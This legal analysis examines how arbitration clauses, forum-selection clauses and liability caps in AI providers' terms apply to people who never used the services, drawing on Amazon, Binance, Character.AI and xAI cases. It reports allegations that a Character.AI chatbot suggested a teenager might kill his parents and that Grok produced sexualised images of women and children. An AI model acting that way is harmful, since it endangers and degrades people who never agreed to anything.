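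An appeal court ruled that the Federal Arbitration Act could never help an outsider to the contract, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. If a state's ordinary contract law lets an outsider enforce an arbitration clause, or binds an outsider to one, federal courts must respect that. The court did not decide whether the advisers seeking arbitration qualified under state law. Justice Antonin Scalia allowed that critics might be right to call the use of estoppel against outsiders "somewhat loose", but left the matter to the states.

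A non-user's position can therefore differ from state to state. She is also at a disadvantage on appeal. A company that asks a federal court to pause a lawsuit for arbitration can appeal immediately if the judge refuses, but a claimant whom the judge sends to arbitration usually has no right to appeal at that point.

### The six routes

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, generally recognises six theories for binding a non-signatory to an arbitration agreement. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2026) quotes them from a recent Texas ruling.

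| Route | How the clause reaches somebody who did not sign it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | She signed another document that adopts the contract containing the clause | A rental application adopts the terms of the AI company behind the landlord's screening software |
| Assumption | She took over the contract, or behaved as if she had | A firm buys a bankrupt competitor and keeps using its AI account |
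| Agency | Somebody with authority to act for her accepted the contract | An assistant opens a chatbot account on his employer's instructions |
| Alter ego | She and the signatory are really the same person, usually because a company is a front for its owner | A man sues over an account that his shell company holds |
| Equitable estoppel | She claims a benefit under the contract while rejecting its arbitration clause | A woman without an account sues a provider for breaking a promise in a user's terms |
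| Third-party beneficiary | The parties meant the contract to benefit her, and she relies on it | An employee sues under her employer's contract for an AI counselling service |

The assaulted neighbour, the defamed councillor and the colleague in the fake nude don't fit any of these. The family that lost a flat because of a screening score might, depending on what the landlord had them sign.

Agency law can bind people to an arbitration clause they never saw. In *Miami Dolphins v. Engwiller* (2025), a woman had accepted football tickets from her employer by logging in to a website whose terms required arbitration. Her daughter, Cameron Engwiller, went to the game with her and later sued the club for negligent security. Engwiller had never held a ticket or seen the terms, but a Florida appeal court sent her to arbitration because she had let her mother present a ticket on her behalf and had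 thereby approved her mother's acceptance of the terms. The club had also relied on that acceptance when it let Engwiller in.

An AI provider might try the same argument against a woman who asks a friend to put her symptoms into his ChatGPT account and then follows the answer. The argument would be weaker there because the provider wouldn't have known she existed, so it could hardly have relied on her approval. A more recent decision, made in June 2026 by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, would also help her. The operator of a listing website wanted to hold people who had sold yachts through brokers to terms that it required the brokers to accept. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Motion to Compel Arbitration*, the court held that the company had to prove an agreement existed, and that nobody approves an agent's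 unauthorised act without being "fully informed" of it. The company had no evidence that the sellers knew about the terms.

### *B.F. v. Amazon*

Equitable estoppel is the most ambitious argument companies have used to force arbitration on people who never accepted their terms. It holds that a person cannot fairly take the benefits of a contract and refuse the rest. The difficulty is deciding what counts as taking the benefits.

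Several children sued Amazon through their guardians in *B.F. v. Amazon.com Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in April 2021. They alleged that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had recorded them without consent, in breach of state wiretapping laws. Their parents had accepted Amazon's terms when they set up their accounts and Alexa, but the children had not accepted any terms. Nobody disputed that the parents would have had to arbitrate the same claims. Both sides agreed that Washington State law applied.

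Amazon first argued that the children had knowingly exploited their parents' contracts by using the service. The Ninth Circuit responded by applying the test from *Townsend v. Quadrant*, a 2012 case in which families had sued a builder over mould, pests and poisonous gases in their new homes. The parents had signed purchase agreements with an arbitration clause. A majority of Washington's Supreme Court held that the clause did not bind the children, because their personal injury claims rested on a duty the builder owed them independently of the agreements. The children suing Amazon relied only on duties under state statutes, which Amazon would have owed them whatever their parents had accepted.

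Amazon also argued that the children's claims were "intertwined" with the contracts and that the children had a close relationship with the people who made them. The court found no Washington decision that accepted this theory, and it noted that courts generally use the theory to make a person who signed an arbitration clause arbitrate with someone who did not. Amazon had signed and was trying to use the theory against children who had not.

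According to *Amazon Can't Force Arbitration of Minors' Privacy Claims Based on Alexa Recordings* on Eric Goldman's blog, the magistrate judge who first considered the case worried that Amazon's reasoning could bind people in a home without notice, since any use of the device might count as a benefit. She distinguished an earlier case in which a man had made a misrepresentation to get the benefits of an Amazon account, whereas Alexa answers anyone close enough to speak to it.

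Most of this carries over to AI services. A guest who talks to a chatbot on someone else's smart speaker is in much the same position as the children, and so is a colleague whose voice ends up in an AI program's record of a meeting. People who never had contact with the service have an even stronger case, because they took no benefit from it. Negligence, product liability, defamation and privacy claims all rest on duties that do not depend on the user's contract. A teenager who lies to get into a parent's account, however, looks more like the man who misled Amazon.

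In *Hayley Tice v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021), a woman sued over Alexa recordings after her husband had accepted the terms. The trial judge held that estoppel required her to arbitrate her complaints about recordings that she or another person had triggered. He let her stay in court only over recordings that Alexa allegedly made when nobody had activated it. The Ninth Circuit sent that complaint to arbitration too, reasoning that the arbitrator should decide whether the clause covered it. The dissenting judge thought that no agreement to arbitrate this complaint existed, and that marriage to a signatory was not enough to create one. The ruling is an unpublished memorandum, so it does not bind later courts, and two months earlier another panel had reached a result less favorable to arbitration under California law.

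Tice had used the device deliberately, which may explain part of the difference. The case also shows why it matters so much whether a clause binds a person at all. Once a court decides that it does, an arbitrator may get to decide how far the clause extends.

### When the victim mentions the terms

The closest recent parallel to an AI victim who is a total stranger to the provider is a cryptocurrency case, the Eleventh Circuit's *In re Philip Martin* (2026). The plaintiffs, who had never been customers of the exchange Binance, alleged that criminals had stolen their cryptocurrency and laundered it through Binance, which had failed to run the checks that banking law requires. Binance's terms required arbitration of any dispute "relating in any way" to the terms, and a federal judge in Florida used estoppel to send the plaintiffs to arbitration. He reasoned that they were complaining about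 Binance's profits from the stolen assets, and that the terms gave Binance the right to charge fees and freeze accounts.

On 19 August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit ordered him to reverse this. Under Florida law, a broad arbitration clause covers a claim only if the claim has a "significant relationship" to the contract, meaning a court would need to consult or interpret the contract to resolve it. A claim for breach of a duty that the law imposes for the public's benefit does not qualify. The plaintiffs had mentioned the fees only to explain why Binance might have ignored its legal duties.

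Victims of AI misuse may well face Binance's argument. A woman who sues a provider for failing to ban her stalker will probably mention that it collected his subscription fees and could have suspended his account, a power OpenAI reserves in its terms. On the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, mentioning these facts would not make the user's contract the basis of her claim. She would rely on negligence, while the Binance plaintiffs relied mostly on statutes, but this should not matter because the Florida test expressly includes common-law duties owed to third parties and the public. Adams's estate, whose claims against OpenAI are in tort, could make the same reply. A claimant who alleges that the provider broke a promise in the terms themselves would have a much weaker case against arbitration.

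The way the plaintiffs won is less encouraging, because they could not appeal and had to seek a writ of mandamus, an extraordinary order from a higher court to a judge. To get it, they had to show that their right was "clear and indisputable" and that they had no other adequate remedy. The judge ordered arbitration on 16 March and withdrew the order on 20 August, according to Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit vacates order compelling nonsignatories to arbitrate crypto-laundering claims* (2026), so the plaintiffs lost five months on a question the appeal court did not consider close.

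### Families of dead users

A dead user's relatives have a harder time avoiding arbitration than other non-users. If the user validly agreed to arbitrate, the estate generally has to arbitrate a survival action. Whether the relatives must also arbitrate a wrongful death claim depends largely on whether the state treats that claim as their own or as derived from the user's rights.

Texas treats a family's wrongful death claim as derived from the dead person's own rights. In *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009), an employee had signed an arbitration agreement with his employer, and his family sued the employer after his death. The Texas Supreme Court held that the agreement bound the family, who had not signed it. Disputing's *2009 Developments in Arbitration Binding Nonsignatories* reports that the court placed relatives in the dead person's "legal shoes", subject to every defence that would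 have worked against him. The court repeated the point in *In re Jindal Saw*, where an appeal court had sent the survival action to arbitration but left the wrongful death claims in court.

Ohio's Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *Peters v. Columbus Steel Castings* (2007). An employee's agreement to arbitrate covered the survival action over his death, but it did not bind his relatives, who held the wrongful death claim themselves. *Arbitrability of Wrongful Death Cases* (Hargrove, 2007) describes a nursing home case in which a Missouri court reasoned similarly. Missouri's statute creates a new claim for the relatives that the dead person could never have brought, so the resident's signature did not bind them.

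California matters most for AI because many of the cases are there and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Its position is close to Ohio's, except for a medical exception that comes from *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010), which bound relatives to a patient's arbitration agreement in a malpractice case because of a California statute on medical negligence. Nursing homes then tried to extend that exception.

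In *Holland v. Silverscreen Healthcare, Inc* (2025), the California Supreme Court limited when relatives must arbitrate under an agreement a patient signed. The parents of a man who died in a nursing facility sued, alleging that it had failed to protect him from falls and infection. He had signed an arbitration agreement that was supposed to bind his family and heirs (Horvitz & Levy, 2026). The trial court sent the claims his parents brought on his behalf to arbitration, but kept their own wrongful death claim. An appeal court held that the wrongful death claim also had to be arbitrated, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the statute has a "limited scope" and requires relatives to arbitrate only if they are suing a medical provider for professional negligence. A claim that a facility neglected a resident's basic care falls outside the statute, according to Advocate Magazine's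 *A turning point for elder-abuse cases*.

California's exception for medical providers should not help a general chatbot company, although a licensed clinic that treated patients through a chatbot might have an argument. For most deaths, then, California law suggests that the parents of a dead ChatGPT user could take their wrongful death claim to a jury while an arbitrator heard the claims their child could have brought. The jury and the arbitrator might reach different findings on the same facts. Under Texas law, the family would probably have to arbitrate everything, so a provider may argue for Texas law when a Texan dies, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both choose California law.

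### Character.AI in Texas, and the Grindr murder

The best-known attempt to send a chatbot injury case to arbitration came in a lawsuit that two families filed in December 2024 against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Tech Policy Press summarises the allegations about a 17-year-old, J.F., and an 11-year-old, B.R. The chatbot allegedly told J.F. that his parents' limits on his screen time were serious child abuse, and suggested that killing them might be a reasonable response. J.F.'s parents could have become victims without ever using the service.

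In April 2025 Judge Roy Payne granted the defendants' requests for arbitration in a brief order that referred to reasons he had given orally (MLex, *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims*, 2025). One family went to the arbitrator, and by October it had told the court about a partial award in its favour on the preliminary question of whether its claims had to be arbitrated (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 2025). The arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover the child's strict liability and negligence claims. The court lifted its stay, or pause, on those claims that month, about six months after granting the requests for arbitration (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). In January 2026 Google and Character agreed to settle this and other cases, according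 to Law360's case record, so no jury heard them.

The children had used the chatbot, so the dispute was more about what the clause covered than about consent. An arbitrator's finding also doesn't bind other courts. Still, the finding suggests that a provider can't count on an arbitrator to read its clause broadly. The delay is probably more relevant to non-users, because a company can cause one even with an argument that eventually fails.

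Miranda Corsette, a 16-year-old from Florida, met Steven Gress through the dating app Grindr in February 2025, and prosecutors have charged him and his partner with killing her. Her estate sued Grindr that June, and on 3 November Judge Tom Barber sent the case to arbitration. The case differs from those of AI victims who never agreed to a provider's terms, because Corsette had opened three accounts and agreed to the arbitration provision each time, according to FOX 13's *Grindr gets arbitration in Gulfport teen murder case*. The estate argued that no contract existed because Grindr's own terms excluded minors (Watermark Out News' *Grindr lawsuit over Gulfport teen's murder won't go to court* (2025)), but the judge rejected that argument.

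Corsette is therefore more like Soelberg, who had a ChatGPT account, than like Soelberg's mother. If Gress had killed a flatmate who had never opened the app, Grindr would have had no obvious way to use Gress's acceptance of its terms to bind the flatmate's estate. The dispute is still going on. In May 2026 Corsette's estate asked the judge to reconsider in light of newer decisions, and in June Grindr responded that those decisions were not precedents, according to Law360's *Farnham v. Grindr, LLC*.

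### Companies outside the contract

Arthur Andersen had no agreement with the people who sued it, but it tried to enforce an arbitration clause that they had accepted with someone else. AI products often involve several companies, so this situation is common. Courts are more willing to let an outsider enforce an arbitration clause against a person who agreed to it than to enforce one against a person who never did.

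Google benefited from that in the Character.AI case. So did Twilio, a communications software company, in a privacy suit that Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Allows Software Vendor to Enforce Website Operator's Arbitration Agreement* (2025) describes. A man had given health information to a company called Keeps, whose website used Twilio's software, and had accepted Keeps' terms. Judge Vince Chhabria sent him to arbitration, writing that he could not "skirt" his agreement with Keeps by suing only Twilio.

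Suppose a patient accepts a hospital's terms to use its chatbot, which runs on a model from a provider she has never dealt with. She is not the provider's user, but if she sues it, the provider may try to use the arbitration clause in the hospital's terms. Recent decisions give her some protection. In *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2025), covered in Cleary Gottlieb's *State and Federal Court Decisions Address Recurring Issues in Consumer Arbitration*, California's Supreme Court refused to let Ford use arbitration clauses in contracts between car buyers and dealers, because the buyers' claims did not depend on those contracts. In *Santiago v. Neno Research* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit also refused to let a data vendor use the arbitration clause of a company whose product it supplied. A claim that a model gave dangerous medical advice would not obviously depend on the hospital's terms either.

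Microsoft has had less success than Google and Twilio. ChatGPT subscribers sued it over an exclusive cloud computing deal with OpenAI that, they claimed, had raised the price of their subscriptions. Microsoft accused them of dodging the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The subscribers answered that Microsoft had no right to use the clause (Koenig, 2026, *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*). In September 2026 the judge refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

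OpenAI's current terms would not make the argument easier, because the rights they give suppliers concern the limitation of liability, not the promise to arbitrate. Microsoft would have an even harder time against Adams's estate, which is also suing it, because neither Microsoft nor the estate is a party to those terms.

A second case, *Woodard v. OpenAI*, might have tested the point but ended too early. In November 2025 criminals attacked Mixpanel, a data analytics company, and the breach allegedly affected people with OpenAI accounts. Consumers and businesses sued both companies. OpenAI invoked its arbitration clause, and Mixpanel asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, partly because the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers and not its own. Alston & Bird report that the plaintiffs withdrew before responding to either request, so the court ruled on neither. Mixpanel's defence would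 have been awkward to combine with a claim to OpenAI's arbitration clause, because it relied on Mixpanel having little to do with those customers.

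## What happens when the injured person also has an account?

More than a billion people use AI, so when one person's use harms another, the victim will often have an account of her own. The assaulted neighbour, for example, may use ChatGPT for recipes. If she has an account, she agreed to arbitrate any claim "arising out of or relating to" OpenAI's terms or services, including claims that arose before the terms existed. That wording doesn't require her own use to have caused the harm, and a lawsuit over what ChatGPT told her attacker plainly relates to ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore try to use her account to force her into arbitration, where she would have no jury. If she had no account, OpenAI would need one of the narrow exceptions, such as estoppel, that let courts bind people who never agreed to the terms.

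An account with Claude would not send her to arbitration, but it would expose her to Anthropic's cap, which covers negligence claims.

### Ashley St. Clair and xAI

In the winter of 2025–26, people on X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Some of the images showed Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator in New York City who has a child with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

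St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, as her lawyers announced in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). xAI moved the case to federal court in Manhattan later that day and also sued her in the Northern District of Texas, according to NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*. The Texas case is a separate lawsuit for breach of contract, though press reports called it a countersuit. xAI alleged that St. Clair had accepted terms requiring lawsuits against the company to be filed in Texas, and that she broke them by suing in New York.

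According to Fortune (2026), she answered that the terms don't apply because she is suing over images that Grok made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, told Newsday that she had never seen a defendant make such a move. Goldberg added that any court would recognise the core of the case, which is that xAI is a public nuisance and its product is not reasonably safe. Neither the nuisance claim nor the safety claim depends on a promise in the terms.

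The New York court has mostly sided with xAI. By 20 January the judge had refused St. Clair's request for an emergency order against further images, although he told xAI to explain why he should not grant one later. He also asked why the case should not go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). At the end of April she asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying" (Curley, *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says* (2026)). On 23 June the New York court enforced the Texas clause against her, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. She petitioned the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, for a writ of mandamus. In early July the judge refused to delay the transfer while she waited, because he thought her petition was unlikely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal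 Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that in August xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit continue. None of these rulings decided whether xAI is liable for the images.

St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms, so she could not argue that xAI had hidden them. Her argument about whose use caused the harm did not keep her case in New York. It might do better against an arbitration clause or a liability cap, because a clause that chooses a court changes where a claim is heard without reducing it, and American judges enforce such clauses almost routinely. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a valid court-selection clause should control in all but unusual cases.

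Under *Atlantic Marine*, when a judge transfers a case because of a forum-selection clause, the first court's rules for choosing which state's law applies don't carry over, so Texas rules would decide whether New York law governs St. Clair's injury. If xAI won damages in its own suit, St. Clair, who says its product abused her, would owe the company money for having sued in the wrong place.

The choice of Texas courts is controversial. X's terms have sent lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas since 15 November 2024, although the company is headquartered in Bastrop, outside that district (Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024)). Eric Goldman, the law professor who welcomed the ruling in *Walters*, calls this "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI's case against St. Clair is before Judge Reed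 O'Connor (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair*), who has presided over two other Musk-related suits and whose 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock.

### Grok's victims without accounts

Three of the four plaintiffs in a proposed class action in San José use X, and each found in early January 2026 that Grok had altered a photograph of them. The fourth, whom the court papers call South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to be an X user. She learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material, and she alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor.

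xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and send it to Texas. It argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" on two notices of updated terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and had not specified which plaintiff saw which. One of the three opened his account in March 2009, when the terms contained no clause binding users to later versions. On the facts alleged, Roe clicked nothing. At the end of September Judge Pitts refused both requests (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). A plaintiff like Roe may help the others in such a dispute, because a judge who enforced the clause against the X users would have to split the case or send a stranger to Texas with them.

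In August a Wyoming woman joined another suit, over thousands of abusive images that Grok allegedly generated from a photograph of her as a child (Mullick, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*, 2026). Three months later two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If a victim has an account, its terms are unlikely to restrict a state's lawsuit. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency that sued over his treatment.

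Having an account matters less in British claims like that of Jess Asato, a member of Parliament who is suing xAI under data protection law. That law protects her because the images Grok made are data about her (JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026)). She wants damages and an order that xAI delete the images and prevent Grok from making more.

xAI has also sued one of its own users over abusive images made with Grok (Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026)). In July 2026, then, the company had lawsuits under way against someone who allegedly made such images and against a woman whom such images depict.

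### Did she agree at all?

An account holder's best first defence is that the sign-up screen never gave her proper notice of the terms. Courts usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must accept by ticking a box or pressing a button. They rarely enforce "browsewrap" terms, because these are behind a link and the user does nothing to accept them. Many AI services use something in between, a "sign-in wrap", where a line near the sign-up button states that continuing means agreeing. The Ninth Circuit enforces these only if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

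xAI lost on this point twice in 2026. Austin Skaggs, a Californian who had opened a Grok account in September 2025, accused the company of passing his private queries to others. xAI tried to move the case to Texas. On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused, in an order that PPC Land describes in detail. The sign-up page had a black background and four buttons, for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them came a line for people who already had accounts, then empty space, and at the very bottom a grey sentence about the terms, with the links in white. The judge reasoned that somebody who had picked a button had no reason to read on, and that white on black stands out but white beside light grey does not. xAI had called the notice "a prominent banner", and she answered that calling it one "does not make it so".

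The judge also found the notice on the chat screen inadequate. xAI claimed that it was directly beneath the box where users type, which she called "patently untrue" because the box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom. She accepted that someone who opens an optional account and uses it for months should expect some terms to apply, but she did not think this made up for a notice he was unlikely to see.

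Devin Rose said that xAI had renewed his $30-a-month subscription without clear warning. xAI sought arbitration under a clause covering "any claims arising out of or relating to" its terms or service, wording very close to OpenAI's. On 22 October Judge Noël Wise refused to send the case to arbitration because Rose had signed up through the same screen as Skaggs (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026)). The clause let users opt out by email within 30 days, but that was little use to somebody who had no proper notice of it.

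Other claimants have lost on slightly different facts. Every case in the table concerned Texas courts except Rose's, which concerned arbitration.

| Date | Case | How the claimant met the terms | Clause enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | *Eliza Labs v. X* | Conceded having seen them | Yes |
| November 2025 | *Taddeo-Waite v. X* | Blue links between the sign-up buttons | Yes |
| June 2026 | *St. Clair v. X.AI* | Conceded having seen them | Yes |
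| August 2026 | *Skaggs v. X.AI* | Grey notice at the foot of the page | No |
| September 2026 | *Doe v. X.AI* | Update notices for three plaintiffs, no alleged account for the fourth | No |
| October 2026 | *Rose v. X.AI* | Same sign-up page as Skaggs | No |

A Grok victim who opened her own account through that page could make Skaggs's argument, and if she won, xAI would have no contract with her, just as it has none with Roe. That argument may not last, though. These are trial court decisions, which other judges need not follow, and Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, expects an appeal and thinks xAI could fix its screens very easily. Once a company makes every user tick a box, a later victim can no longer argue that she had no notice of the terms.

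An injured person with an account may still have an argument based on how the terms can be changed. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (August 2026), which Goldman also discusses, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, considered a website where tenants pay rent. Its operator could change the terms at any time without notice, and visiting the site counted as accepting them. The court held that, under Maryland law, a promise to arbitrate is not a real promise if one side can rewrite it at will. Nearly all the AI contracts in Newman and Sawicki's sample also allow one-sided changes, but a provider that gives users fair warning would be in a better position than the rent website's operator.

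### Does the agreement reach somebody else's use?

If the neighbour did accept the terms, she can argue that they cover only her own dealings with the provider. The law professor David Horton wrote in 2020 about "infinite" arbitration clauses, which cover every dispute between two parties, whatever it concerns and whenever it arises. In *Smith v. Steinkamp* (2003), a case about payday loans, Judge Richard Posner considered a lender who murdered a borrower to discourage other people from defaulting. He wrote that a literal reading of such a clause would send her family's lawsuit to arbitration, which he thought absurd.

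Courts disagree about how literally to read these clauses. AT&T's mobile phone contracts required customers to arbitrate all disputes, including those with its affiliates. AT&T later bought the satellite television company DIRECTV, and phone customers sued DIRECTV over marketing calls. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit sent one of them to arbitration in *Mey v. DIRECTV*. The Ninth Circuit refused to compel arbitration in *Revitch v. DIRECTV*, reasoning that a person signing up for a mobile phone would not expect to give up claims against a company AT&T did not yet own.

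The best-known attempt to apply an account's terms to an unrelated injury never reached a ruling. Kanokporn Tangsuan, a doctor, died of an allergic reaction in October 2023 after eating at a restaurant in Disney Springs, a shopping and dining complex at Disney's Florida resort. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the restaurant and Disney. In 2024 Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration, partly because Piccolo had signed up for a trial of its streaming service, Disney+, in 2019, and the terms covered disputes with Disney's affiliates. His lawyers called the argument preposterous and said he was suing on behalf of his wife's estate, which had agreed to nothing. Disney dropped the argument that August after a public outcry.

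OpenAI's clause is narrower than Disney's because it covers only disputes related to OpenAI's terms or services. It would not cover a claim by a pedestrian hit by an OpenAI delivery van. But the narrower wording does little to help the neighbour, because her lawsuit is about ChatGPT.

The neighbour has a closer comparison in *Victoria v. Superior Court* (1985), a California case. A patient alleged that a hospital orderly had raped her, and her health plan tried to send her claim to arbitration under a clause about the services it provided. The California Supreme Court read the ambiguous wording against the plan and held that the clause did not cover the assault. The neighbour could say that an attack planned with another customer's account is just as remote from what she signed up for. OpenAI would reply that "relating to" is broader than the health plan's wording, which is a reasonable point.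 It seems judges could reasonably differ, and the answer might depend on how much they care about what an ordinary customer would have expected.

### Is the agreement too unfair to enforce?

Unconscionability has a procedural element, how the company got the other side's agreement, and a substantive element, how one-sided the terms are. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the California Supreme Court required some of each, on a sliding scale. The more oppressive the terms, the less evidence of unfair bargaining a court needs, and vice versa. The arbitration agreement in that case required employees to arbitrate claims over dismissal and restricted what they could recover, while the employer kept its right to sue. The court refused to enforce any of it.

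An arbitration clause's unlimited reach can be evidence that it is unfair. In *Cook v. University of Southern California* (2024), a California appeal court refused to enforce an agreement that required an employee to arbitrate all claims against the university for ever, even those unrelated to her job. The neighbour could cite that decision if a court read OpenAI's clause broadly enough to cover the assault.

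She would have more difficulty with the clause on batches. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a system for handling many similar claims. Ticket buyers had accused Ticketmaster and its owner of abusing their market power, and Ticketmaster's terms sent disputes to a new arbitration firm that would hear a few test cases and apply the results to the remaining claims. Later claimants would have no say in the test cases and might not know about them. The rules also restricted the evidence claimants could obtain and gave them an unequal right of appeal. The court found the terms both procedurally and substantively unconscionable, noting among other things that Ticketmaster could change them without prior notice.

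OpenAI's system is milder. If 1,000 people brought similar claims through the same lawyers, the claims would be split into 20 batches of 50, each with one arbitrator, one set of fees and one hearing. Every claimant belongs to a batch, and the terms don't make the result in one batch binding on the next. If a court strikes down the batching, the claims go ahead individually. OpenAI must arbitrate too, although it can go to court for an order against abuse of its services. That exception probably benefits OpenAI more than its users. Users can also opt out within 30 days, which weighs heavily against a finding of procedural unconscionability in the Ninth Circuit. OpenAI's clause would therefore probably survive a challenge based on *Heckman* alone.

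The right to opt out is a less convincing argument in the neighbour's case. A new user can perhaps weigh the risk of a billing dispute when deciding whether to opt out, but she can hardly be expected to do so in case a stranger later uses the same product to plan an attack on her.

Only someone the contract would otherwise bind, such as an account holder, the estate of a dead user, or a relative whom a court has held to a user's clause, needs to argue that it is unconscionable. A non-user can deny that she made any agreement, and the company would then have to prove that she did, whereas anyone who argues unconscionability has to prove it. Roe would need that argument only as a fallback, if xAI persuaded a court that its terms bound her.

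### Caps and Civil Code section 1668

An account holder who escapes arbitration may still face the liability cap. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their terms. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to a person or property, or breaking the law.

For a long time it was unclear whether section 1668 of California's Civil Code applied to clauses that only limit damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a food company alleged that its manufacturer had copied its barbecue sauce and tried to sell the copy to Trader Joe's, the food company's main customer. Their contract ruled out lost profits and punitive damages. The California Supreme Court held that a company cannot limit its damages for wilful injury, though it can still limit what it owes for simply breaking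 a contract. A $100 cap should therefore fail if a provider harmed somebody on purpose.

Few claims against AI companies are of that kind, but some Grok claims might come close. Asato's lawyers allege that xAI weakened its safety filters and that Grok's hidden instructions placed "no restrictions" on adult sexual content. Facts like these could help a California claimant argue that the company did more than make a mistake. California courts also refuse to enforce releases for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care.

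Ordinary negligence is harder. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), Hugo Tunkl had signed a release as a condition of admission to a university hospital, and he sued over the treatment he received there. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest. It listed six signs of such a contract, not all of which need be present:

- the business is of a kind that suits public regulation;
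- it provides a service of great importance, often a practical necessity;
- it offers the service to anyone who qualifies;
- it has much more bargaining power than the customer;
- it uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence;
- the customer puts herself or her property under its control.

Chatbots fit several of these quite well. Anyone can sign up, nobody negotiates, and OpenAI does not sell an account with a higher cap. Whether a chatbot is a practical necessity is debatable, but the argument that it is one gets stronger as more people depend on chatbots for work or medical questions. The last sign fits least well, because Tunkl was in the hospital's care, while a person typing at home controls what she does with the answer. The neighbour can reply that she had no control over the conversation that endangered her, but she did not place herself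 in OpenAI's hands either. California courts have applied *Tunkl* to child care and refused to apply it to gyms and ski slopes, so a general chatbot could fall on either side.

### Should courts refuse to enforce AI terms?

The defences above apply to one clause and one case at a time. In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow and the law professor Nancy Kim argue for a broader rule. Until there are regulations specific to the industry, they say, courts should not enforce adhesion contracts (standard terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis) that change the ordinary rules of tort and commercial law for AI products.

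Fortnow and Kim start from the law that applies when a contract is silent, namely product liability and the sales rules in the Uniform Commercial Code, which try to balance the interests of buyers and sellers. Both may fail to cover AI, because judges disagree about whether software is a product or a service, and companies often license it instead of selling it. Even where the rules apply, a company can use its terms to replace many of them, which Fortnow and Kim call the "contracts trap". They think it catches people especially when technology gets ahead of regulation, and they point to Facebook and Google, which used their terms to fend off or delay lawsuits when the law on online tracking was unclear. They also object that OpenAI's 2023 terms offered even paid services "as is", a phrase more typical of free or unfinished products. In their view, who pays for an injury may affect how carefully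 companies build and release products, so unread terms can weaken safety as well as compensation.

The most serious legal objection is that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements for worse treatment, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017). A state court decision refusing to enforce arbitration clauses in AI contracts would probably be reversed, even if the same rule also covered caps and disclaimers. The Act does not protect caps and disclaimers, so the proposal would work better for those.

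Another objection is that a provider facing unlimited claims from hundreds of millions of users might charge more or withdraw its free plans. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), when it enforced a clause on a cruise ticket that specified where passengers could sue, partly because passengers benefit from lower fares when a company saves on lawsuits. Judges would also have to decide which software counts as AI, which legislatures are better placed to do. The proposal is meant to be temporary, but Fortnow and Kim wrote before most AI statutes existed, and it isn't clear how much regulation would be enough to end it.

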